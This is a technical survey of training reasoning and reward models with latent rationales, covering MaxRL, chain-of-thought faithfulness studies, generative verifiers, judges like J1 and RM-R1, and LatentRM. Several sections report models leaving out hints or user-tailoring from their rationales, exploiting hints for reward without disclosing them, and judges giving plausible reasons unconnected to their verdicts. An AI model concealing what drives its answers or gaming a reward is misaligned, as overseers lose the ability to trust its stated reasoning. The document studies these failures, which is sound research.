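∇ log p = ∇ pass@1 + ½ ∇ pass@2 + ⅓ ∇ pass@3 + …

Here pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts is right. Sampling more responses includes more terms of the sum. With 16 responses, a question with an accuracy of 0.1 gets about 8 times the weight it has under the plain policy gradient, compared with 10 times under exact maximum likelihood. When no sampled response to a question is correct, TRICE uses a correct one stored earlier, while MaxRL makes no update from that question until it samples a new correct response.

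The experiments trained Qwen3 base models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on about 50,000 math problems. On four benchmarks, MaxRL matched or beat GRPO with a single attempt. In seven of the eight combinations of model and benchmark, it also raised pass@k above both GRPO and the original model. It needed 2.3 to 19.2 times fewer samples to reach GRPO's pass@k, assuming a perfect checker picks out the right one. GRPO's pass@k declined at large k. A longer experiment trained a 360-million-parameter model for up to 50 passes over GSM8K. GRPO peaked after about 10 passes, and MaxRL overtook it at around 30.

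Pass@k doesn't measure whether rationales differ, although the MaxRL paper describes its pass@k results as less loss of diversity. For a single question, pass@k is 1 − (1−p)^k, where p is the model's accuracy on that question. A model that gets each of two questions right half the time and a model that always gets one right and the other wrong both have a pass@1 of 0.5, but their pass@8 scores are 0.996 and 0.5. MaxRL therefore has an advantage because it keeps some chance of success on more questions. The paper reports that GRPO drove accuracy on individual questions toward 0 or 1, while MaxRL kept a broad spread.

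For any single question, all these objectives move the model toward the same posterior. Changing the weighting between questions therefore can't make a rationale more faithful or easier to read, and those properties must be measured separately.

### Hints that rationales leave out

The most common test of faithfulness adds a hint to a question and checks whether the model mentions it. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) is an influential example. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), the researchers inserted six kinds of hint into multiple-choice questions from MMLU and GPQA, such as an answer suggested by the user or a marking in the question's metadata. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of the cases where it changed the model's answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. Rationales that left out the hint were longer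 than those that mentioned it.

According to Young's summary of training with outcome rewards, disclosure improved modestly at first and then leveled off. When training made a model exploit hints more often to earn reward, its rationales still mentioned them less than 2% of the time. This supports the claim that the model came to use hints more without reporting them more, which is weaker than Young's conclusion that outcome-based training actively separates behavior from stated reasoning. The objective doesn't favor reporting hints, because rationales that lead to the rewarded answer earn the same reward whether or not they mention the hint.

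Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions. Disclosure rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and depended more on the model family and training method than on size. Models disclosed suggestions from the user 53.9% of the time and hints that appealed to consistency only 35.5% of the time. The rates also depend on the classifier. Three classifiers applied to the same 10,276 responses gave overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points, and they barely agreed when the hint was a suggestion from the user.

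*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer test of 15 open-weight models with up to 1.6 trillion parameters, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and GLM 5.2. The test used questions without a checkable answer, such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees. Each prompt also contained evidence of the user's leanings, either stated in a summary or left for the model to infer from raw material such as emails. This evidence appeared either in the user's message or in a software tool's output.

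Their criterion requires the rationale to record a decision to tailor the answer to the user; a mention is not enough. All 15 models recorded such a decision less often when they had to infer the preference, and less often when it came through a tool. The gap between user messages and tool outputs ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. This matters for agents, which get much of their information from tools.

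The test can't establish that the user's preference caused each answer. Answers matched the user's side in 43% to 58% of cases, depending on the condition. The experiment used cues for both sides of every issue, so a model that ignored the cue and always picked a side would also match about half the time. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by keeping only cases where the model had taken no firm position without the cue, but some of the apparent concealment may still be coincidence.

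### Answers settled before the rationale

A rationale could also be unfaithful because the model's answer is fixed before it starts writing the rationale. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, looked for answers fixed in advance inside five instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. The models answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether a sentence about sports was plausible.

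The researchers recorded each model's internal activations at the last token before the rationale. They subtracted the average activation for questions the model went on to answer "no" from the average for those it answered "yes" to get a direction in activation space. They then measured how closely the activations on new questions aligned with that direction. On most tasks, a randomly chosen "yes" case scored higher than a randomly chosen "no" case over 90% of the time. The exception was a logic task, at 69% to 88%.

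They then added or subtracted this direction while the model wrote, to push it toward the opposite answer. This changed answers more often than equally large pushes in unrelated directions did. In one case, a steered model justified its new answer by writing that the soccer player Lionel Messi is a basketball player.

An AI judge classified a sample of 200 rationales for answers that steering had turned from right to wrong. It found false premises in 155 (77.5%) and conclusions that didn't follow from the stated reasoning in 148 (74%), including 108 rationales with both defects. It wrongly rated 5 as sound. When it classified the same sample again, it gave the same final label 81.5% of the time.

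These percentages come from models artificially steered toward a wrong answer, so they aren't error rates for normal use. Strong steering also damages a model's reasoning in general, and the share of rationales with both defects rose as the steering got stronger. Cox and colleagues also acknowledge that they steered the tokens of the final answer along with the rationale, which could change the answer directly.

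Cox and colleagues used a simpler test that avoids these problems. They replaced the rationale with an ellipsis and asked for the answer. In 18 of 20 combinations of model and task, at most 20% of previously right answers changed. But a rationale can still change the answer a model would give without one. On questions about anachronisms, replacing the rationale with a misleading one changed 52% to 78% of answers.

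None of the five models had gone through the kind of reinforcement learning this section describes, but the researchers also tested one that had, GPT-OSS 20B. Its answers were harder to predict in advance on most tasks, and steering had almost no effect. They suggest that such training makes the answer depend more on the text, although a result from one model isn't enough to establish that.

### Before and after training

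Comparing the same model before and after training gives better evidence of what the training does. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for Qwen2.5-3B on 40 puzzle tasks, using two measures.

Causal importance measures how much the model's answer depends on its rationale. The researchers cut the rationale off after each token, make the model answer at once, and compare the probability of its final answer at that point with the probability after the full rationale. The score is the Jensen–Shannon divergence (a symmetric relative of KL) between the two, averaged over all cutoffs. If the probability never changes, the score is 0. If it is 0.1 for the first half of the rationale and 0.9 after that, the score is about 0.18 with natural logarithms.

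Sufficiency measures whether the rationale contains enough for an outside reader. After the stated answer is deleted, another model receives the rationale, once with the question and once without it. The rationale counts as sufficient if that model gives the same answer both times.

After training, causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency fell on 17. Causal importance ended below 0.1 on 18 tasks. Both scores rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. In a task about transforming matrices, accuracy improved while the rationales shrank to general plans that left out the intermediate matrices.

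The sufficiency score probably makes these rationales look harder to follow than they are. A rationale with an instruction like "reverse each row" fails the test if it doesn't repeat the matrix, even though someone who can see the question could carry out the instruction. The causal measure doesn't have this weakness.

Other comparisons also find that reinforcement learning does not automatically improve faithfulness. *RFEval* (2026) tests how models respond to altered reasoning, and reports that reinforcement learning can reduce faithfulness. It describes one failure, silent correction, in which the model reaches the right answer without acknowledging that it has departed from the preceding reasoning. *FaithRL* (2026) found that GRPO did not meaningfully increase the share of faithful steps. However, it judges steps against a reference solution, which is closer to checking soundness than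 faithfulness.

More accurate models also don't necessarily write more readable rationales. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, gave parts of rationales from 12 reasoning models to much weaker models and measured how often the weaker models could finish the problem. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the 12, at 81%, but its rationales ranked eleventh for helpfulness. Kimi-K2-Thinking's rationales ranked first, though its accuracy was 70%. More accurate models tended to write slightly less helpful rationales (a correlation of −0.39), and differences in length didn't explain this. The study compares models that were already trained, so it can't show that reinforcement learning caused the difference.

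### When a problem requires written steps

A good reply to these findings is that hint tests mostly use questions a model can answer without much working, so the answer depends little on the rationale. If a problem is too hard to solve without written steps, a rationale that doesn't help compute the answer will end in a wrong answer and receive no reward. The posterior then favors rationales in which the model works out the answer.

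The 40 puzzle tasks support this, since the rationales tended to be empty where the model didn't need them. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues also trained models to answer directly, with no rationale. On tasks where the rationales had ended up with low scores on both measures, the direct models were about as accurate, averaging 5 points higher. On the other tasks, the models trained with rationales were 18 points more accurate.

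The probing experiments support the same conclusion, though less clearly. Writing a rationale raised Gemma 2 9B's accuracy on the logic task from 65.4% to 89.6%, and its answers were harder to predict in advance on that task than on the others. But the smaller Gemma model's answers on the logic task were even harder to predict, and it gained nothing from writing a rationale. The need for a rationale also varies by question. When the researchers removed the larger model's rationales on the logic task, 80% of its right answers stayed the same.

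Even a necessary rationale can be incomplete, because the model has to write down only the steps it can't do internally. Suppose a model can multiply 34 by 38 internally but can't multiply 34 by 138. It might write "3400 + 1292 = 4692". The model would fail without this text, but the text doesn't explain where 1292 came from. A more capable model can skip more steps because it can do more internally. Roytburg and colleagues warn that a compressed rationale may leave out exactly the steps that a weaker reader needs.

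A rationale that a model needs to reach its answer can also omit an influence that the model can use without writing out any reasoning. For example, a model might need a page of algebra to solve a problem but choose between two interpretations of the problem because the user hinted at one. If the rationale showed only the algebra the model used, it would leave out part of the reason for the answer.

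Training that goes beyond a correctness reward can fill these gaps. For eight tasks with scores near zero, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues fine-tuned the model before reinforcement learning on rationales from a stronger model, which was told to explain the steps as if to a student. With 512 of these examples, sufficiency after reinforcement learning was about 0.75, compared with less than 0.1 without them, and accuracy also rose. This again gives up the advantage of not needing written rationales. In another experiment, they instead added either the causal importance score or the sufficiency score to the reward, without using these examples. Both scores generally improved, and accuracy stayed about the same as with the correctness reward alone.

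## Reward models that write out their verdict

Developers rely on reward models, usually scalar ones, to judge qualities that a program can't check, such as whether a reply to an upset user is kind. Ankner, Paul and colleagues (2024), in *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models*, point out that a scalar model has to do all its reasoning in a single pass through the network. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, add that compressing varied human judgments into one number can lead the model to overweight surface features such as length and formatting.

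A scalar reward model can miss a simple error even in grade-school math. In one problem, Hulu and Disney Plus cost $10 each, with 20% off for buying both. The candidate solution is fluent and neatly laid out, but it gives a price of $8 for the pair instead of $16. A scalar model gave this solution a 0.999 probability of being correct, while a model that first checked each step in writing gave it 0.0015.

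### Generative verifiers

That example comes from Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*. Their input x is a problem with a candidate solution, the label y records whether the solution is correct, and the rationale z is a written check of its steps. After the check, the model answers the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?", and the probability of "Yes" is the score. Different checks of the same solution can lead to different probabilities, so the verifier samples K of them and averages:

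score = (1/K) × Σ p(Yes|x,zᵢ), with each zᵢ drawn from p(z|x)

Averaging the probability of "Yes" over several checks directly estimates its marginal likelihood. Zhang and colleagues call this majority voting, although it doesn't count votes, and they normally use 32 checks. One wrong solution to a harder algebra problem got an average of 0.438, close enough to 0.5 that a single check could easily have been misleading.

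The rationale is latent only when the verifier is in use. It is observed during training, because Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote the checks for the GSM8K problems and the verifier learned to imitate them. Zhang and colleagues kept only checks with the right verdict, but a random guess passes that filter half the time, so they also showed Gemini a reference solution. This made the resulting verifier much better. Gemini still had to find where the candidate solution went wrong, whereas STaR's hint gives the model the label. That may be why the reference did no obvious harm.

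Zhang and colleagues had the verifiers pick the best of several solutions by Gemini 1.0 Pro, which raised accuracy on GSM8K from 73% to 93.4%. The same verifier, trained only on grade-school problems, also raised accuracy on competition problems from 28% to 44.6%. On college mathematics questions from MMLU, accuracy was 47.6% with no verifier, 53.0% with a scalar verifier and 56.1% with the generative one. A version that answered "Yes" or "No" without writing a check did about as well as the scalar model or slightly better, so most of the gain came from the written checks. On GSM8K, averaging the verdicts from two sampled checks was enough to beat the single most probable check at all three model sizes, and more samples brought further gains.

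### Critique-out-loud models

Ankner and colleagues keep the scalar score but have the model write a critique of the response first. The data contain a prompt, two responses and a preference between them. Training has three steps:

1. A stronger model, Llama-3.1-405B, writes a critique of each response, and the reward model learns to imitate these critiques.
2. The reward model writes its own critiques, which replace the originals in the dataset.
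3. The model learns to score each response given its own critique, while continuing to train on the critiques so that it doesn't lose the ability to write them.

If A is the preferred response, the loss in the third step is

−log [1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A, critique of A) − r(B, critique of B))))] − λ × log p(both critiques)

The first term is the Bradley–Terry loss with the critiques as additional context. In latent-variable terms, it gives the supervised half of the Jensen bound's gradient. The other half, which would make a critique more likely if it led to a better prediction, is missing, so critiques are rewarded only for resembling earlier ones. Lee and colleagues add that half in LatentRM, which they compare with scalar, generative and combined models.

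On RewardBench, a test of whether reward models pick the better of two responses, critiques raised average accuracy by 4.65 points for an 8-billion-parameter model and 5.84 for a 70-billion-parameter one. When the reward models selected the best of 16 responses on ArenaHard, the gains in win rate were smaller, at 1.84 and 0.89 points.

The second training step was essential. When Ankner and colleagues trained the scoring on Llama-3.1-405B's critiques instead of the model's own, the model learned to score using critiques it couldn't write itself, and RewardBench accuracy fell by 5.60 points for the smaller model and 3.03 for the larger. The smaller model lost more accuracy than it had gained from using critiques at all.

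Averaging scores over 16 critiques helped only on RewardBench's reasoning questions, by at most 0.70 points, and not on ArenaHard. This method averages scores, whereas the marginal likelihood averages probabilities. Suppose response A leads by 4 points under one set of critiques and trails by 1 under another. The average lead of 1.5 gives A a 0.82 probability of being preferred, but the average of the two probabilities is 0.63.

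### J1 and RM-R1

J1 and RM-R1 train the rationale by reinforcement learning on the verdict, which replaces some or all of the imitation of critiques. Each training example contains two responses and a label for the better one. The model writes an evaluation and then names a winner. GRPO trains it with a reward for naming the winner that matches the label, regardless of the evaluation's content.

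*J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used no human preferences. For each of 17,000 user prompts, a language model wrote an altered version of the prompt and answered it, and that answer served as the worse response to the original. For 5,000 math problems, the worse response was one with a wrong answer.

Judges often favor a response because of its position, so one variant of J1 earns a reward only if it picks the right response in both orders. With the 8-billion-parameter model, this raised the share of pairs judged correctly in both orders from 39.1% to 43.9% on the PPE Correctness benchmark. It also rewards fewer lucky guesses, since random verdicts are right in both orders only a quarter of the time. A judge that favors longer responses would still be rewarded as often as before, because length doesn't change with the order.

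Another variant scores one response at a time, so the order of the responses can't affect the scores. Training rewards it when the better response gets the higher score. At the same size, it judged 53.8% of the pairs correctly and tied on 9.4%.

The main 70-billion-parameter model scored 69.6% overall on PPE, compared with 65.8% before training and 67.5% for the best scalar model in the comparison. Taking the most common verdict from 32 evaluations raised its score to 70.4%. Nearly all the improvement from training came on questions with checkable answers, where accuracy rose from 65.7% to 72.9%. On human preferences, accuracy rose only from 65.9% to 66.3%.

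*RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) first trains its reward model to imitate about 8,700 answer-conditioned rationales, which stronger models such as o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote to justify a label they had been shown. Reinforcement learning follows, with a reward of 1 for a right verdict and −1 for a wrong one. The model is prompted to solve math and coding questions itself before judging, and to write weighted criteria for other questions.

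Giving wrong verdicts a reward of −1 instead of 0 should make no difference under standard GRPO, because the advantages are the same. Yet when Whitehouse and colleagues added a negative reward to J1, accuracy fell from 73.4% to 70.8% on one benchmark and rose from 42.0% to 44.9% on another. If they used the standard formula, training runs can differ this much by chance.

RM-R1's best 32-billion-parameter version averaged 81.5% over three benchmarks, compared with 78.8% for the best scalar model. The scalar model still led on RewardBench, by 95.1% to 90.9%. In a separate comparison that isolates the effect of the rationales, training the same Qwen model on the same data gave an average of 77.4% with verdicts alone and 81.2% with the full method.

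Chen and colleagues describe the evaluations as highly interpretable and faithful to their own criteria. Their evidence is a case study about the symptoms of sickle-cell disease. A model trained without the imitation stage preferred a tidy list, while RM-R1 gave accuracy the most weight and identified symptoms in the list that aren't typical of the disease. One well-chosen example can't show how often the evaluations are that good.

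### Comparing judges' reasons with human reasons

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, measured how often 19 language models gave the same reasons as people. They used HelpSteer3, a dataset in which human experts explain their preferences. GPT-5 split each explanation into separate, specific points, and the researchers kept examples with three to seven points. Each judge then listed its five main reasons, and another model matched them one-to-one with the human points. The resulting score is called rationale consistency:

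average over examples of (total match score / number of human points)

In one example, a user wanted advertisements of at most 100 characters for a game called Tips. Human experts chose response B and gave four reasons, including that response A left out the game's name and exceeded the limit. OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini also chose B. o3 counted the characters and identified the missing name, and its explanation matched three of the experts' four reasons. o3-mini's explanation cited B's emoji and its heading "Under 100 Characters" as strengths, and it matched none of the experts' reasons.

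Across the whole test, o3-mini was about as accurate as o3, but its rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. Even the best models scored only around 0.4. A perfect score was impossible on some examples because five reasons can't cover seven human points, and a second person might have given different reasons. The ranking of models is more reliable than the absolute scores, and it stayed similar on a set of creative-writing examples with different annotators (a rank correlation of 0.85).

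Training on the verdict alone made the reasons worse. Rationale consistency fell from 0.251 to 0.211 on HelpSteer3 and from 0.239 to 0.168 on creative writing. The share of reasons that praised one response without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%.

Wang and colleagues call this "deceptive alignment", but the test measures agreement with people, not deception or even faithfulness. A judge that decided by length would score well if it first recited the usual human reasons, and badly if it said it was going by length.

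Lai and colleagues ask a narrower question: when a judge picks the right response, how often do its reasons miss the point? Gemini 3 Pro wrote a reference explanation for each pair and then checked whether the judge had identified the decisive difference. On HelpSteer3, where the references summarize human explanations, the results included:

| Judge | Right verdicts (%) | Right verdicts with bad reasons (%) |
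|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 78.1 | 5.6 |
| GPT-5 (thinking) | 76.0 | 11.7 |
| RM-R1, from Qwen-Instruct 32B | 75.1 | 32.9 |
| RM-R1, from DeepSeek-distilled Qwen 32B | 73.2 | 50.7 |
| RRM-32B | 74.7 | 59.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.1 | 40.0 |
| Qwen3-14B, trained on verdicts | 75.5 | 46.9 |

Accuracy varies by only about five points, but the rate of bad reasons varies tenfold. Gemini 3 Pro's figure probably makes it look better than it is, because it was judging itself against references it had written. RM-R1's rates are hard to reconcile with the claim that its evaluations are reliably transparent. The version trained to imitate stronger models' justifications before reinforcement learning did better than the version trained with reinforcement learning alone, though the two also started from different models.

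Verdict-only training didn't always make matters worse. For the smaller Qwen3-8B, it lowered the rate on HelpSteer3 from 45.8% to 44.6%, but raised it by one to two points on two other benchmarks.

A judge's bad reasons may also affect the language model that learns from it. Lai and colleagues used RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, which are almost equally accurate, to train copies of the same model. The copy trained with RRM-32B got much worse even as its reward kept rising. Across all seven judges tested this way, the trained model's performance correlated at 0.947 with the share of pairs on which the judge gave both a right verdict and good reasons, compared with 0.366 for accuracy alone. But most of that difference comes from RRM-32B. Among the other six judges, the correlations are about 0.90 and 0.81.

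### Rewarding the reasons as well as the verdict

Wang and colleagues then trained judges with a reward that multiplies two quantities: 1 or 0 for the verdict, and a score for how well the listed reasons match the human ones. The score is average precision, which favors putting the matching reasons first:

average precision = Σ (share of the first k reasons that match) / number of human points, summing over each position k that holds a match

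With four human points, matches in first and third place give (1 + 2/3)/4 = 0.42, while matches in second and fourth place give (1/2 + 1/2)/4 = 0.25.

This changes the ranking in the three-rationale example from the first section, where every objective based only on the label put "A is longer" first. Suppose the rater chose A because it was correct, so "A is correct" scores 1 for its reason and "A is longer" scores 0. Their expected rewards become 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 and 0.95 × 0 = 0.

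Accuracy was higher than with verdict-only training of the same 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, rising from 84.9% to 87.1% on RM-Bench and from 75.7% to 82.0% on JudgeBench. Rationale consistency reached 0.372 on HelpSteer3, the source of the training data. The improvement in rationales carried over only weakly to creative writing, where consistency was 0.253, compared with 0.239 for the untrained model. A language model trained with this judge still scored 69.1% on a creative-writing test, compared with 62.0% for one trained with the verdict-only judge.

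When Wang and colleagues rewarded only the reasons, the judge gave verdicts that were inconsistent with its own reasoning. This is the clearest sign in these experiments that good reasons don't ensure a verdict based on them. Multiplying the reward for the reasons by the reward for the verdict makes both right more often, but it doesn't require the reasons to cause the verdict.

The method needs human explanations for its training pairs. Wang and colleagues argue that this adds little work if annotators already write down their reasons, but acknowledge that the need for high-quality annotation limits how far the method can scale. Lai and colleagues avoid most of the human work by having Gemini 3 Pro write the reference explanations. Their judge is rewarded only if its verdict is right and another model accepts its reasons. This cut Qwen3-14B's rate of bad reasons on HelpSteer3 to 29.2%. But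 for most of the training data, Gemini wrote the explanations after seeing the label, so they may be plausible justifications that nobody had in mind.

In October 2026, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, combined 12,000 pairs that had human critiques with 48,000 that had only labels. A helper model learns from the human critiques to list the key points that a good evaluation should cover. A second helper marks each point as matched, missing or incorrect in the judge's evaluation, and the judge's reward is

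1 + λ × 2m / (2m + u + 2e) if the verdict is right, and 0 if it is wrong

where m, u and e are the numbers of matched, missing and incorrect points. Three matches, one omission and one error give a fraction of 0.67. Badly formatted outputs get −1. If every sampled verdict for a pair is wrong, the judge revises one evaluation using the list of points, without being told the right verdict, and learns from the revision if it succeeds. The helpers are needed only during training. Li and colleagues report better results than verdict-only training and two earlier methods that reward reasons, on seven benchmarks and with two base models.

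Because this reward adds the two parts instead of multiplying them, a right verdict with worthless reasons still gets a reward of 1. In the three-rationale example, "A is correct" would overtake "A is longer" only if λ were above 0.58. The label-only pairs reintroduce another weakness, because on those the first helper is rewarded for listing points that separate evaluations with right verdicts from those with wrong ones. If raters tend to prefer longer responses, "notes that A is longer" could qualify as a key point, and only the continued training on human critiques counteracts this.

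## LatentRM: a reward model trained end to end through its rationales

LatentRM, released in July 2026 by Lee and colleagues at Peking University and Tencent, rewards a rationale according to the log-probability that a separate scoring network assigns to the observed ranking given that rationale. Critique-out-loud models instead learn their critiques by imitation, while J1 and RM-R1 learn from whether their written verdict is right. Lee and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, LatentRM is the first reward model combining a rationale generator with a separate scoring network to treat the rationale as a latent variable.

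### Two networks and a ranking

The first network, the generator, receives a prompt and k candidate responses, where k can differ between prompts. It writes a rationale in three parts:

1. a rubric, which identifies the type of task and ranks the qualities that matter (for a reasoning question, a correct final answer comes before presentation);
2. an evaluation of each response against the rubric;
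3. a score from 0.0 to 10.0 for each response, with no ties.

The second network, the scorer, starts as a copy of the generator, but a vector w of random numbers replaces the layer that predicts words. The scorer reads the prompt, the responses and the rationale. Just before each written score, it has a hidden state h, the list of numbers in its last layer at that point in the text. The reward for that response is

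s = w · h

A developer who uses LatentRM to train another language model rewards that model with s, not with the scores written in the text.

Language models of this kind process text left to right, so the first reward can depend on the rubric and all the evaluations but not on any written score. The second reward can also depend on the first written score, but not on the second. Every reward can depend on the original question and responses.

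To link the rewards to a ranking, Lee and colleagues use the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to more than two responses. If the responses are numbered from best to worst, the probability of the whole ranking is

p(y|x,z) = product over i of exp(s_i) / [exp(s_i) + … + exp(s_k)]

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) explains the formula as a series of choices, in which someone picks the best response, then the best of those left, and so on. Suppose three responses have rewards of 2, 1 and 0. The first wins the first choice with probability 7.39/11.11 = 0.665, and the second wins the next with probability 2.72/3.72 = 0.731, so the full ranking has probability 0.486. With two responses, there is only one choice to make, and the formula is the same as Bradley–Terry. If responses are tied in the data, the model adds up the probabilities of all the rankings that fit.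 In this example, a tie for second place has probability 0.665.

The Plackett–Luce model assumes that the odds of preferring one response to another don't depend on which other responses are in the list. In LatentRM this is true only when the rewards are held fixed. The generator compares all the candidates in one rationale, so removing a response can change what it writes about the others, and therefore their rewards.

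### The objective and its two gradients

LatentRM is trained to maximize the log marginal likelihood of the ranking. Lee and colleagues decided against training a separate model q that sees the label when it writes rationales, because of the cost and the risk of spurious justifications. Such justifications are easy to write for preferences, since a model that knows which response the rater chose can praise it for its detail if it is long or its brevity if it is short. The experiments on answer-conditioned rationales support this concern, although the damage depended heavily on the prompt.

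*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) uses numerical latent variables, which are more conventional than text. It uses a language model as the inference network and retains the ELBO's KL term in the objective to keep the latent variables sparse and make the reward model harder to exploit.

LatentRM maximizes the Jensen bound instead, using rationales that the generator writes without the label. Writing θ for the generator's parameters and φ for the scorer's, the two gradients are

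for the scorer: average of ∇φ log p(y|x,z)

for the generator: average of log p(y|x,z) × ∇θ log p(z|x)

These are the supervised term and the policy gradient from JEPO, but here they update separate networks. The label trains the generator only through the scorer's log-probability.

For the Plackett–Luce model, the gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to the reward of the response in place i is 1 minus the sum of that response's probabilities of being chosen at each stage up to and including stage i. With rewards of 2, 1 and 0 for the first, second and third responses, the gradients are +0.335, +0.024 and −0.359. They shrink toward zero as the scorer's probability for the correct order approaches 1.

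Hiding the label from the generator prevents it from tailoring its justification to that label, but the generator can still learn the raters' biases, such as a preference for longer responses.

### One training step

Suppose a user asks for a Python function that removes duplicates from a list and keeps the original order. Response A does this in one line. Response B comes with a long explanation, but its method loses the order. The rater prefers A. The generator writes three rationales, and the scorer turns each into a pair of rewards (all the numbers are invented):

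| Rationale | Written scores (A, B) | Rewards (A, B) | Probability of the label | Log-probability | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B loses the order, so it fails the task | 8.5, 4.0 | 1.5, −0.5 | 0.881 | −0.127 | +0.324 |
| Both work, and B explains more | 7.0, 8.0 | 0.2, 0.6 | 0.401 | −0.913 | −0.462 |
| B loses the order but is very clear | 7.0, 7.5 | 0.6, −0.4 | 0.731 | −0.313 | +0.138 |

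Each rationale's advantage is the label's log-probability given that rationale, minus the group's average of −0.451. If the generator was equally likely to write each of the three rationales, a moderate step changes their probabilities from 33% each to 44%, 20% and 36%. Meanwhile, the scorer's update raises A's reward and lowers B's, most strongly after the second rationale, where its error was largest. If this update brings the label's probabilities to 0.887, 0.475 and 0.757, the two updates together raise the Jensen bound from −0.451 to −0.302 and the marginal likelihood from 0.67 to 0.76.

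The third rationale has a positive advantage even though its written scores put B first. It mentions the decisive flaw, and the scorer ranks the responses correctly when given it. The update makes the whole text more likely, including the wrong written scores. A generator rewarded for correct written scores would get +1 for the first rationale and −1 for each of the others, so training would discourage the third as much as the second.

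During training, the generator writes eight rationales per prompt. A rationale with the wrong format gets an advantage 1 below that of the worst valid rationale in its group. If all eight are invalid, each gets an advantage of −1. Lee and colleagues don't divide the advantages by their standard deviation, so a prompt where the choice of rationale hardly matters produces only a small update.

### Results with a 4-billion-parameter model

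All the main comparisons use Qwen3-4B-Instruct. The data cover general chat, mathematics, science and code, safety, and adversarial examples. Lee and colleagues first discarded the 40% of examples that small networks could predict most easily from hand-built text features that might reveal a preference for length or style. This left 43,201 training examples and 4,799 test examples.

Three other models were trained on the same data. The scalar model scores each response separately, without a rationale. The generative model writes a rationale and scores, and is trained by reinforcement learning with Kendall's τ as its reward. For a ranking without ties, τ is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. The multitask model has the same two networks as LatentRM, but its generator is rewarded for the τ of its written scores,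 not for helping the scorer.

| Model | Log-likelihood | Kendall's τ | RM-Bench (%) | PPE Correctness (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar | −1.175 | 0.673 | 75.7 | 65.8 |
| Generative | not applicable | 0.588 | 81.3 | 64.0 |
| Multitask | −1.053 | 0.706 | 81.7 | 71.9 |
| LatentRM | −1.031 | 0.712 | 82.8 | 72.1 |

The first two columns are averages over the test examples, and the others show accuracy on outside benchmarks. Converted from log-likelihoods, the geometric mean probability assigned to the right ranking is 31% for the scalar model, 35% for the multitask model and 36% for LatentRM.

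RM-Bench gives good evidence that rationales help. In its hard pairs, the better response has a plain style and the worse one a more attractive style, while in its easy pairs style favors the better response. The scalar model's accuracy falls from 86.7% on the easy pairs to 61.6% on the hard ones, while LatentRM's falls only from 83.5% to 81.3%. The multitask model's accuracy falls about as little, from 82.0% to 80.1%, so most of this robustness comes from writing a rationale rather than from the latent-variable objective.

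The evidence for the objective itself is much weaker. LatentRM leads the multitask model by 1.1 points on RM-Bench and 0.2 on PPE Correctness. Each model was trained only once, with random seed 42, because training was expensive. In J1's experiments, a change to the reward that should have made no difference under standard GRPO moved accuracy by more than two points. LatentRM does lead in every category of RM-Bench and four of the five parts of PPE Correctness, but testing the same two trained models on more categories can't replace repeated runs. Lee and colleagues also mention a small KL penalty only for the baselines, so the two models may differ in more than their reward.

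LatentRM does worse than the scalar model on some data. On the safety data, its log-likelihood was −0.199, compared with −0.142 for the multitask model and −0.109 for the scalar one. Its τ implies that it ranked about 92.5% of those pairs correctly, compared with 96.5% for the scalar model. Lee and colleagues suspect that training concentrated on general chat and mathematics, which make up 70% of the data. That can't be the whole explanation, because the science and adversarial sets were as small as the safety set and LatentRM did best on both. The problem may be limited to this dataset, since LatentRM had the highest safety score on RM-Bench. On the instruction-following part of PPE Correctness, LatentRM scored 55.4% and the scalar model 64.1%, and the other two models with rationales also did badly.

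A scalar model can make up much of the difference with more data. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) presents scalar models trained on 26 million preference pairs, about 600 times as many examples as LatentRM had. The version built on Qwen3-4B scored 81.6% on RM-Bench and 74.7% on PPE Correctness, roughly level with LatentRM. A version built on Llama-3.1-8B scored 92.8% and 83.4%. On the hard pairs of RM-Bench, however, the Qwen3-4B version scored only 67.9%, well below LatentRM, so the additional data did less to correct its preference for attractive style.

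Lee and colleagues also used each reward model to train a copy of Qwen3-4B-Instruct for 100 steps, and had a larger Qwen model compare their responses, with a correction for length. The LatentRM copy won 56.9% of comparisons against the original model, 58.5% against the scalar model's copy, 51.5% against the generative model's and 52.0% against the multitask model's. With about 1,000 prompts, chance can move a win rate by around three points in either direction, so the last two results are close to a tie. The LatentRM copy wrote the shortest responses of the four, at 1,289 tokens on average, so longer responses don't explain its wins.

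### When the written scores contradict the rewards

LatentRM's reward can differ from its written score, whereas a generative reward model uses its written score as the reward. To see how often the two agree in LatentRM, Lee and colleagues took the responses labelled best and worst for each test example and compared the gap between their written scores with the gap between their rewards. When the written scores ranked the two responses correctly, the rewards usually separated them clearly. When the written scores ranked them incorrectly, LatentRM's rewards were often still in the right order, which was much less common with the multitask model.

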